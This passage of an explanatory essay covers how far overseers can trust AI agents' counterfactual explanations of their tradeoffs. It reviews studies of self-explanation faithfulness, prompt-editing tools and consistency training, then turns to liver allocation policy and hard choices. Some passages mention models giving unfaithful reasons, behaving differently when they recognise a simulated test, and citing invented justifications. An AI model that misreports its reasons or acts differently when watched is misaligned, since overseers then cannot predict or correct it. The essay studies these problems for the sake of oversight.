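With no expected collisions, the town centre would be faster and safer than the ring road, so any van would switch. This answer is valid but useless, like o3's choice of the biggest house. The answer of 7.5 is false, and an overseer who believed it would conclude that the rate is below 1.7. But if the overseer tests it and sees it fail, the lower limit on the rate rises from 1.2 to 1.7. An overseer can therefore learn more from a small change that fails than from a large one that works, provided somebody runs the test.

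The model could also have changed the other attribute and answered that it would switch if the ring road took just over 30 minutes. The ring road would then take ten extra minutes and prevent five collisions, which again gives a rate of 2 minutes per collision. If the two switching points implied different rates, the model would not be minimising a weighted sum of travel time and collisions.

Models do better when they edit ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one text implies another. The largest model in each of two families flipped its own answer with 82% to 96% of its edits, even though the instructions asked for minimal ones. But a review has no obvious equivalent of 6.9 collisions. In one example, a model turned a "dull, predictable" film into an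 engaging and enjoyable one, when changing one criticism might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't look for the smallest edit that would work. They measured how much of the text stayed the same, which they point out doesn't establish minimality.

They also tried having the models first list the words that had decided the answer. The resulting edits usually overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but didn't consistently flip more answers. An overseer who judged these edits by how sensible they looked would have overrated them.

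### Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

An explanation doesn't have to locate the exact switching point to be useful. Researchers who study counterfactual simulatability ask whether it helps someone predict how the model will answer a related question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models make such predictions with and without explanations, and calculated

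gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they correct 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two details. Explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Most of the benefit didn't require self-knowledge, since explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer worked almost as well. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the gain was 36% with a model's own explanations and 32% with another family's.

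In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on rather than swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contradicting that principle. The men died in both cases. Moral dilemmas also had the smallest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. This is discouraging for an overseer who wants to know how an agent resolves conflicts between objectives.

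Seeing a model's explanations helped people predict its answers less than it helped other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Two language models made similar predictions about three models, including GPT-4. With explanations, the weaker one improved by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. On the questions that both people and language models answered, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for people here.

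*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well a language model could predict three other models' answers to a second question about a passage. Reading the reasoning that a model wrote before its first answer improved these predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while reading an explanation written afterwards improved them by only about 3 to 4. But much of the reasoning was information about the passage that also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18.

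### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Someone who can run the model doesn't need to ask it for an explanation first. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd behaviour and tests possible causes. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
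2. Have another language model flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, while removing the rest of the program made almost no difference, so the names probably misled Gemma.

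In another case, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the system moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity might have explained why the model chose this show rather than an obscure one, but the show's position on the list clearly mattered more.

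Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labelled features. A strong language model read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them.

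The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a quirk into a model. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as something that isn't in the prompt. The causes that CHIVE finds are usually already in the prompt, but the predictor lacks the link between cause and behaviour. The tool that describes activations in words stated this link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

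Training on the experiments worked better. The researchers trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases from the same source, conversations from a safety-testing tool, and questions with planted hints, none of which had appeared in training. On the first two, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when reading the same transcripts, although Opus is a much stronger model than the smaller Qwen.

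This doesn't seem to be introspection. In a separate test with two small models, a model trained to predict itself did no better than the other model trained to predict it from the same data. An overseer could therefore train a separate model to predict the agent and leave the agent unchanged.

Training models to write open-ended explanations helped the larger Qwen recognise when a planted hint had affected its answer, but not the smaller one. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident claims about specific edits that were often wrong. An overseer who already predicts the agent well might do better to ignore such an explanation until someone has tested it.

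### Training explanations and behaviour to agree

If a model's explanation and behaviour disagree, training can change either one. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when the two agree. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote rules for handling kinds of sensitive requests and responded to actual requests in separate conversations. A panel of language-model judges scored whether the responses followed the rules.

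Explanation training changes the rules to fit the behaviour. As a test, another language model read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule were accurate. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. In a simpler task, models imitated coins with different biases and then stated each bias. For coins left out of this training, the fit between the stated biases and the models' own flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

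Behaviour training instead changes the responses to fit the rules. It cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Llama also followed its rules more often, so it refused 62% of the requests written from them, up from 36%. But on a separate set of borderline requests, another model still predicted Llama's responses less accurately with the rules than without them. Behaviour training makes sense if an overseer approves of the stated rule and wants the agent to follow it. An overseer who wants to find out what the agent already does needs explanation training, because behaviour training would change that behaviour.

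Rewarding agreement can also encourage vagueness. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards saying they followed the principle "be safe", which is compatible with almost anything. They countered this partly by asking for specific conditions. The training requests also had to include both ones the model would refuse and ones it would answer. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so its training did little to show where it would refuse. Similarly, if one road were both faster and safer on every training trip, a van could claim any exchange rate between speed and safety without contradicting its choices.

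An explanation can also go out of date as further training changes the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to explain its answers while its behaviour was changing. Its explanations matched its current behaviour when at least 70% of the training examples described that behaviour correctly. At 60% or below, they matched neither its current nor its original behaviour. A developer could therefore leave some outdated examples in the training data, but would have to check how many there were.

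### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test explanations on different tasks. A model has to locate its threshold to find the smallest change that flips its answer, but it may only have to identify which considerations matter, and in which direction, to help someone predict its next answer.

Suppose the van's model accepts a delay of up to two minutes per collision prevented, but its explanations imply a limit of four. A predictor who relies on the explanations will be wrong only when the safer road adds between two and four minutes per collision prevented. If trips were spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes per collision prevented, the predictor would be right 90% of the time, even though the implied limit is twice the real one. A good score for predicting typical choices is therefore weak evidence that the model has described its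 tradeoff accurately.

The choice of cases also matters, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it may account for the different results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models explained decisions about people such as patients and employees, where the obvious reasons are often the right ones. CHIVE selects behaviour that looks strange, where a plausible explanation is more likely to be wrong. Overseers need explanations most for strange behaviour, so the negative results are probably the better guide to how far they can rely on a model's explanations.

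### When to run the agent again

If an overseer can safely edit the situation and run the agent again, that is usually better than asking the agent what it would have done. Karvonen and colleagues say their own prediction task has little use when someone can run the edited prompt. Their investigations cost about one to two dollars each, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

Asking is still useful for deciding what to test. For example, the agent might suggest removing the street market from the description. It does little harm if some of its suggestions are wrong.

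*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. The overseer therefore usually needs to run both the original and the edited version several times.

With enough runs, the overseer can find the exchange rate without asking the model for it. At 4 expected collisions, the town centre is as safe as the ring road and faster, and at 9 the model chose the ring road, so the switching point must lie between 4 and 9. The overseer tries 6.5, sees that the model usually takes the town centre, and moves on to 7.75, halfway to 9. Five such steps narrow the range to between about 6.97 and 7.13, which puts the rate between 1.92 and 2.02 minutes per collision. At 30 runs per step, this takes 150 runs.

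Rare failures are harder to study. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, there is about a 75% chance that thirty runs will miss it. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses. Some possible causes are also difficult to edit. If an agent behaved well because it suspected a test but never said so, the suspicion may not come from any one sentence in the prompt, so the overseer may have nothing obvious to remove.

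Long tasks add another difficulty. CHIVE's main experiments stopped each response after 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. An agent that works on a project for days makes many choices, and an edit at the start could change most of them. The overseer could save the agent's files and conversation just before the choice in question and rerun the agent from there. This isolates one decision, but it shows where the other option would have led only if the rerun continues to the end. Even then, customers and colleagues may respond differently the second time.

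If the agent has already sent a payment or given a patient a drug, nobody can undo the action and try the alternative. The overseer can put a copy of the agent in a simulation, but the copy may behave differently if it recognises the test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models did. For actions like these, the overseer should find the switching points before giving the agent any authority, and require human approval for cases outside the tested range.

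## Choosing a liver allocation policy when no fixed weights are right

An overseer who has measured an agent's exchange rate still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Some choices may have no single right rate, and allocating donated livers seems to be one of them. A liver could go to a patient near the donor's hospital or to a sicker patient hundreds of miles away. Offering livers more widely makes access more equal between regions, but they spend longer in transit, which costs money and can damage them.

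### Hundreds of simulated policies

In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues compared simulated policies for deciding who is offered a liver first. They ran each policy 20 times on American records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011, and recorded deaths, transport distances and times, the percentage of livers flown, and how much patients' sickness at transplant differed between regions.

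The policies belonged to seven schemes. Some divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital and work outwards. The simplest, continuous scoring, deals with the most urgent cases first and then ranks everyone else in the country by

score = MELD − λ × distance.

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, measures how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. λ is the number of points a patient loses for each nautical mile from the donor's hospital. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 32 and is 500 miles away, and another has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 27 and 27.5, so the nearer patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.005, their totals are 29.5 and 27.75, so the sicker patient gets it.

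Once someone has fixed λ, it is easy to explain why one patient came before another, but it is much harder to explain why λ should be 0.01 rather than 0.005. The philosophy paper *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025, revised 2026) uses the liver study to separate these two questions. Each policy ranks patients automatically, so the difficult choice is between policies. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies, identified those that were worse than another on some outcomes and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the Pareto-optimal ones.

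Policymakers can't base that choice on λ, because they can't infer much about deaths from a rate of points per mile. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, explain that it is hard to predict how a given set of score weights will affect a whole waiting list. They built a tool that searches for the score weights that come closest to producing the outcomes policymakers specify. They used it to help design the American policy for lungs, in force since March 2023, which they projected would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list. McDermott and Balfour (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, set out a plan to search thousands of liver policies in the same way.

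### When every policy is a reasonable foil

Here are five liver allocation policies with invented results. The regional gap is the difference, in MELD points, between how sick patients must be to get a liver in the best-served and worst-served regions. Each of the last three columns multiplies the gap by a rate and adds the extra deaths. The rate is the number of extra deaths per year that someone would accept to narrow the gap by one point.

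| Policy | Extra deaths per year | Regional gap | Total at a rate of 3 | Total at 8 | Total at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 27 | 72 | 108 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 63 | 68 | 72 |
| D | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| E | 30 | 6 | 48 | 78 | 102 |

Policy E is worse than B on both counts. The other four are Pareto-optimal, and a patient group could reasonably name any of them as the foil. Suppose a committee picks B. If it used a weighted sum, choosing B over A implies a rate of at least 5, and choosing B over C implies a rate of at most 10. Choosing B over D only implies a rate below 36, so it doesn't narrow the range. The comparisons with B's two nearest neighbours are therefore enough to bound the rate, even if the contrast class contains every policy on the frontier. A committee that says its rate is 8 has explained why it chose B over each of the others.

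But suppose the members think any rate from 3 to 12 is defensible. If they explain their choice by saying "Because our rate is 8", they still have to explain why it is 8 rather than 4 or 11, and nothing in the simulation can justify that.

The contrast class is also limited to policies that somebody thought to simulate. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* proposes geographical schemes that were not on the list, and a new scheme could beat a policy that had looked Pareto-optimal. The same paper notes that the standard liver simulator predicts which offers hospitals will accept using data from a time when livers travelled less widely. A hospital used to local offers may have turned down distant ones that it would take under a new policy.

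### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can exclude a policy that many people would consider the obvious compromise. The van had a route like this, which was Pareto-optimal but lost at every exchange rate. Among liver policies, the exclusion can be hard to notice from contrastive answers. Suppose a planner scores three policies from 0 to 10 on deaths and on regional inequality, where lower is better:

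| Policy | Deaths | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 10 |
| Most equal | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |

Let *w* be the share of the weight on deaths, with the rest on inequality. The compromise always totals 6. The policy with the fewest deaths totals 10(1 − *w*), so the compromise has a lower total only when *w* is below 0.4. The most equal policy totals 10*w*, so the compromise has a lower total only when *w* is above 0.6. The compromise therefore never has the lowest total of the three, because *w* can't be both below 0.4 and above 0.6.

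Suppose the planner has *w* at 0.7 and recommends the policy with the fewest deaths. A patient group asks why it didn't recommend the compromise. The planner replies that it puts 70% of the weight on deaths and would have ranked the compromise above this policy at any weight under 40%. This is true, and the group can check it. The group might then spend a year persuading the committee to lower the weight on deaths to 35%, and find that the planner now recommends the most equal policy. If the group asks again, it gets another true answer, that the compromise would have beaten this policy at any weight above 60%. The group will learn that no weight selects the compromise only if someone combines the two answers or asks directly whether any weight would.

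Suppose instead that a committee chooses the compromise and defends it against each rival by citing weights. It needs *w* below 0.4 in one answer and above 0.6 in the other, so no single weighted sum produced the choice. The choice can still be reasonable, because a committee that wants to keep the worst score as low as possible would pick the compromise, whose worst score is 6, over its rivals, whose worst score is 10.

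A committee that minimises deaths subject to a limit of 7 on inequality would do the same. People who design organ policies often work with limits. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* looked for score weights that would reduce deaths without increasing the current travel burden. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes maximising the expected benefit of transplants without ever passing over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. An answer that cites a limit is just as testable as one that cites a rate, although someone still has to justify the limit. If the limit on inequality really was 7, lowering it to 5 should make the committee switch to the most equal policy.

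There is one good argument for excluding the compromise. If the network used each extreme policy half of the time and the results averaged out, both scores would be 5, which is better than the compromise's 6 and 6. Such mixtures can matter in theory. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) shows that in one model of organ waiting lists, mixtures of fixed priority rules describe everything a policy can achieve. But a patient who lost a liver because it arrived on a day for the other rule might not accept the mixture, and a choice that happens only once can't be averaged.

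### Neither better nor equal

The second difficulty is that a weighted sum cannot represent incommensurable options, which are neither ranked nor equal, because it always ranks one option above the other or gives them the same total. This difficulty would remain even if weighted sums could select every reasonable policy. Wang's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He could have known exactly what each choice would achieve and still have found neither better.

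The small-improvement test is the usual way to tell incommensurability from equality. Suppose a committee prefers neither B nor C in the first table. To test whether it considers them equally good, we can offer it C+, which has the same regional gap as C but five fewer deaths. C+ is plainly better than C, so if B and C were equally good, C+ would have to be better than B. If the committee still has no preference between C+ and B, then B and C were not equal. This only follows if the committee believes the improvement is real, so the test is uninformative if five deaths are within the simulator's margin of error.

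Incommensurability is a relation between options, and options that trade off different objectives aren't always incommensurable. Lives and regional fairness are very different, but few people would struggle to choose between C and D, because D closes a gap of one point while resulting in 140 more deaths a year.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls one form of this relation "parity". Two options on a par can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes Chang's description of such options as "in the same neighborhood of value" while being very different in kind. The choice between them may matter a great deal, unlike a choice between two identical tins of soup.

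Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz have a different account, which Wang adopts. They hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. They compare this to a jury inside one person's head, where each juror has a complete ranking and the person has a firm preference only if the jurors agree. This explains the small-improvement test, because if some jurors strongly favour B and others strongly favour C, five fewer deaths under C won't make them agree.

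### Why Wang thinks optimisers can't recognise a hard choice

Wang calls a choice between incommensurable options a "hard choice" and argues that no AI agent designed as an optimiser can identify one. Wang considers the two main ways to optimise several objectives.

An agent that minimises a weighted sum assigns a number to every option, so it must treat any two options as ranked or tied. It can't represent them as incommensurable, which is what makes the choice hard for a person. The other approach is to compute the Pareto-optimal options and stop there, which keeps B and C but also keeps D. In Wang's more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be Pareto-optimal, because each provides something the other doesn't. Pareto-optimality also doesn't separate incommensurable options from equal ones. A shopper might be exactly indifferent between three apples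 with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and both baskets would be Pareto-optimal because each has more of one fruit.

Looking for hesitation doesn't help either, because an agent that gives two options a 50% chance each might regard them as equally good or might lack information.

Wang gives the planner in a self-driving car as an example of an agent in current use. At each step, the planner takes the path with the best weighted sum of scores for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and much of the research looks for weights that keep the planner reliable in different driving conditions. According to Wang, nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. Suppose such a car says it passed close to a cyclist rather than braking because the gain in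 progress outweighed the added risk. That answer may be faithful, but engineers may have chosen the exchange rate between progress and risk because it made the car drive smoothly on a test track.

Wang describes three kinds of trouble that follow:

- Many methods of aligning an agent with human values need precise weights, and there may be no correct ones to give it.
- People may distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without a qualm.
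- Researchers who train agents on human choices can't tell a real preference from an arbitrary pick. Someone who books Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over.

The third argument is the most serious for an overseer. Fitting weights to a committee's decisions will produce an exchange rate even if its members would have been just as content with a different decision. The argument from distrust seems weaker because, as Wang concedes, ordinary computer programs have made choices for people for decades, and nobody has required them to find any of those choices hard.

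### An ensemble that has to agree

As a remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only if they all agree. Wang has not built such an agent, but the first table shows how it would work if its three rules used rates of 3, 8 and 12 deaths per point.

All three rules rank C above D and B above E, so the agent rejects D and E. A list of Pareto-optimal policies would still include D. The rules with rates of 3 and 8 rank B above C, but the rule with a rate of 12 ranks C above B. The agent therefore has no preference between B and C and reports a hard choice. If C had five fewer deaths, its totals would be 58, 63 and 67 against B's 35, 60 and 80, so the rules would still disagree, as the small-improvement test requires. If C had 30 fewer deaths, all three rules would rank it above B and the choice would no longer be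 hard.

The result depends heavily on which rates the agent is given. With rates of 6, 7 and 9, every rule would put B first, and the agent would report an easy choice. So the agent identifies hard choices only relative to a range that somebody else declared permissible. This is still useful, because a committee may find it easier to agree that 3 and 12 are both defensible and 50 is not than to agree on 8. But an overseer who hears that a choice was easy should ask who set the range and whether a slightly wider one would change the result.

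Engineers already use similar calculations, called robust optimisation, when they are unsure of the right weights. Wang says that robust optimisation is for cases where one set of weights is correct but nobody knows which, while the ensemble is for cases where several are permissible and none is uniquely correct. But an agent's disagreeing rules would look much the same in both cases, and the difference is in what the designers meant by them.

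The ensemble also has the problem with compromises. Suppose one rule puts 30% of the weight on deaths and another puts 70%. Each extreme policy comes first under one rule, and the compromise comes second under both. If the agent compares policies in pairs, the compromise counts as a reasonable choice, because it ranks above each extreme under one of the rules. If the agent instead lists only the policies that come first under at least one rule, it leaves the compromise out. Wang's proposal concerns pairs and doesn't settle which list an agent should report when there are three or more options. For a committee choosing a liver policy, the pairwise list seems safer because it shows the members the compromise.

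### Whether the hardness is real

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that hard choices are hard only because of ignorance. On their view, there is a correct rate for trading deaths against regional fairness, but people don't know it. Wang replies that Sartre's student could know every fact about the outcomes and still be stuck. An epistemicist can answer that the student would still not know how much each outcome matters. It's difficult to see what evidence could settle this, because the student would behave the same way whichever side is right.

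The disagreement affects whether the committee has reason to average the rates 3, 8 and 12. If one of them is correct and the committee thinks them equally likely, it makes sense to use their average of about 7.7 and choose B. If all three are permissible and there is nothing further to know, the committee has no special reason to use the average, and B is one of three defensible choices.

Some of the difficulty in allocating livers comes from not knowing the facts. Bertsimas and colleagues tested policies with both MELD and a newer measure of urgency. In their simulations of the district policy then in use, the newer measure reduced deaths by an average of 418 a year. According to McDermott and Balfour, the committee kept MELD for the first version after hearing that simulation is a poor way to compare measures of urgency. Better data could settle which measure to use, but not how many deaths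 a fairer map is worth.

Some of it is disagreement between people. Wang sets this aside by imagining experts who agree completely that several sets of weights are permissible. Dobbe and colleagues argue that a hard choice is political when it affects many parties with different interests and unequal power. Okada's model shows why regions might fight over allocation. If some regions supply more organs than others, a policy that treats every patient equally often takes so many from the high-supply regions that they would do better on their own. OPTN's *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines* describes how the network that makes American transplant policy invited the public to compare considerations that might go into a liver score. Its method turns these comparisons into numerical weights. If half the public wanted a rate of 3 and the other half a rate of 12, a single averaged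 weight would hide the conflict.

Another objection is that language models can already label a choice as hard. Wang answers that a model prompted about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text rather than weighing objectives of its own. At best it could learn to predict which choices people call hard. Wang doubts that even this is practical, because few people distinguish "incommensurable" from "equal" or "I'm not sure", so there is little suitable training data.

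This reply fits an adviser better than an agent. If a language model can book the flight or route the van, its overseer has to treat the result as a choice, whatever process produced it. But Wang is right that the label by itself shows little. A model may label two policies impossible to rank and then choose the same one in all 50 runs. An overseer could have it label a comparison "better", "equal" or "neither", and then slightly improve one option. A model that had answered "equal" should now prefer the improved option. If it doesn't, either the first answer was wrong or its preferences are too unstable for the test to be very informative.

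### What a contrastive answer can still explain

Suppose the ensemble agent has to recommend a policy, but its rules disagree about whether B or C is better. Its program then picks whichever is listed first, which is B. If someone asks why it recommended B rather than C, the faithful answer is that its rules disagreed and B came first. This answer satisfies Lipton's difference condition, since B's place in the list was a cause of the recommendation and C had no such place. It explains the recommendation but gives no reason to think that B is better than C.

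The agent would have recommended C if C had come first in the list, so it did not choose B because B causes 40 fewer deaths a year. Citing the deaths would be more persuasive, and they do count in favour of B, but that would justify the choice rather than explain it. The two are easy to confuse here because in a hard choice there are always good reasons for the option picked. If the agent cites the deaths as its reason, an overseer can expose the false answer by reversing the list and running the agent again.

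If the agent instead decides by a simulated coin toss, the result of the toss fully explains the choice, and asking for more reasons only encourages the agent to invent some.

The procedure can still be justified. Under continuous scoring, Bertsimas and colleagues broke ties between patients by how long each had been listed at their current level of illness or a lower one. A longer wait doesn't show that a patient will benefit more from the liver, but people can defend it as a fair tiebreaker before knowing who will gain. Alphabetical order would be harder to defend. One of the seven schemes also rounds distances to the nearest 50 nautical miles, so that trivial differences in location don't decide who gets a liver. Small differences still matter near the cutoffs, since 124 miles rounds to 100 and 126 rounds to 150.

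People affected by a decision may reject a tie-break when they expected a reason. In early 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) published a letter from patient groups about a change to the lung score. The groups were concerned that the change appeared to override the expert committee's unanimous recommendations, and they asked how expert input and clinical evidence had informed the decision. This is a contrastive question, and the foil is the version the committee recommended. If the officials believed both versions were defensible, they could say so, but they would still have to explain why they didn't leave the choice to the committee.

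### Asking a person, reporting a range or picking

Wang attributes to Chang the view that an agent facing a hard choice should hand it to a person. Unlike the agent, a person can think again about what matters and come to prefer one option. Wang calls this resolving the choice, as opposed to just picking. There is time to do this for a national liver policy, and most people would want humans to decide.

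Even so, delay has a drawback. The American liver committee began work on its new score in December 2021. In July 2025 the federal agency in charge, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), told it to pause. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that the work was not cancelled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to deal first with organs being allocated to patients out of order. While the committee waits, hospitals continue to allocate livers under the existing policy, which is one of the options. An AI agent that halts has similarly chosen, in effect, whatever happens while it is halted.

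Halting is worse for a car in traffic. Wang notes that driving may involve many hard choices, and that handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious dangers. Frequent requests also wear people down. Someone who has to settle 200 hard choices a day will probably start approving whatever the agent lists first, so the outcomes will depend on the agent's tie-break rather than the person's judgment.

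The agent could instead report how the choice depends on the weights. For the first table, it would say that A is best at rates below 5, B between 5 and 10, C between 10 and 140, and D above that. Anyone can check these figures, which show where a value judgement is needed without making it. A committee can do most of this work in advance, and the tool that Papalexopoulos and colleagues built lets people without technical training change the objectives and limits and see new policies in nearly real time. With a dozen considerations, however, the choice depends on many weights at once, and few people could take in the full answer. The report should also list compromises that are not best under any weights, because the committee would otherwise never see them. If the agent has half a second to act, the report can only be a record for someone to read later.

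Picking is the fastest response, and it is honest if the agent says that it picked. Random picks may also be fairer than a fixed rule. If a van always breaks ties in favour of the first road on its list, the same residents get the traffic every day. Wang's main worry is accountability, because a random pick partly disconnects what an agent does from its objectives. Tossing a coin also seems the wrong way for Sartre's student to decide.

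Repeated picking can also leave an agent with a worse policy than the one it started with. Suppose an agent starts with C+, which has 55 extra deaths and a regional gap of one point. At the first review, it finds B and C+ incommensurable and picks B. At the next, C+ is no longer on offer, so it compares B with C and picks C. Each pick was permissible, but C has five more deaths than C+ and the same regional gap. The agent can avoid this by recording the options it gives up and refusing any new option that is worse than one of them.

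Wang considers a fourth response, letting agents resolve hard choices as people do, by revising their own objectives. No known technology does this the way people do, and Wang is wary of it because an agent that can change its objectives might change them for the worse. Revising objectives would also make contrastive answers much harder to use. An agent could truthfully say it chose B because its rate is 8, even though its rate had been 12 that morning, and an overseer could learn little about today's choices from tomorrow's.

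For most agents, it is sensible to separate the decisions that can wait from those that can't, as transplant systems do. People argue about the policy for months or years, and the rule then ranks patients at once when a liver becomes available. Similarly, a council might decide that any rate from 1 to 5 minutes per collision is acceptable, and that the van should choose at random when different rates in that range favour different roads. The preferred road changes between the town centre and the ring road at a rate of 1.2, which is inside the range, so the van would pick one at random, set off without delay, and record that the choice was random. If the log later showed that nine in ten of these picks were for the town centre, the council would know that the van wasn't choosing at random.
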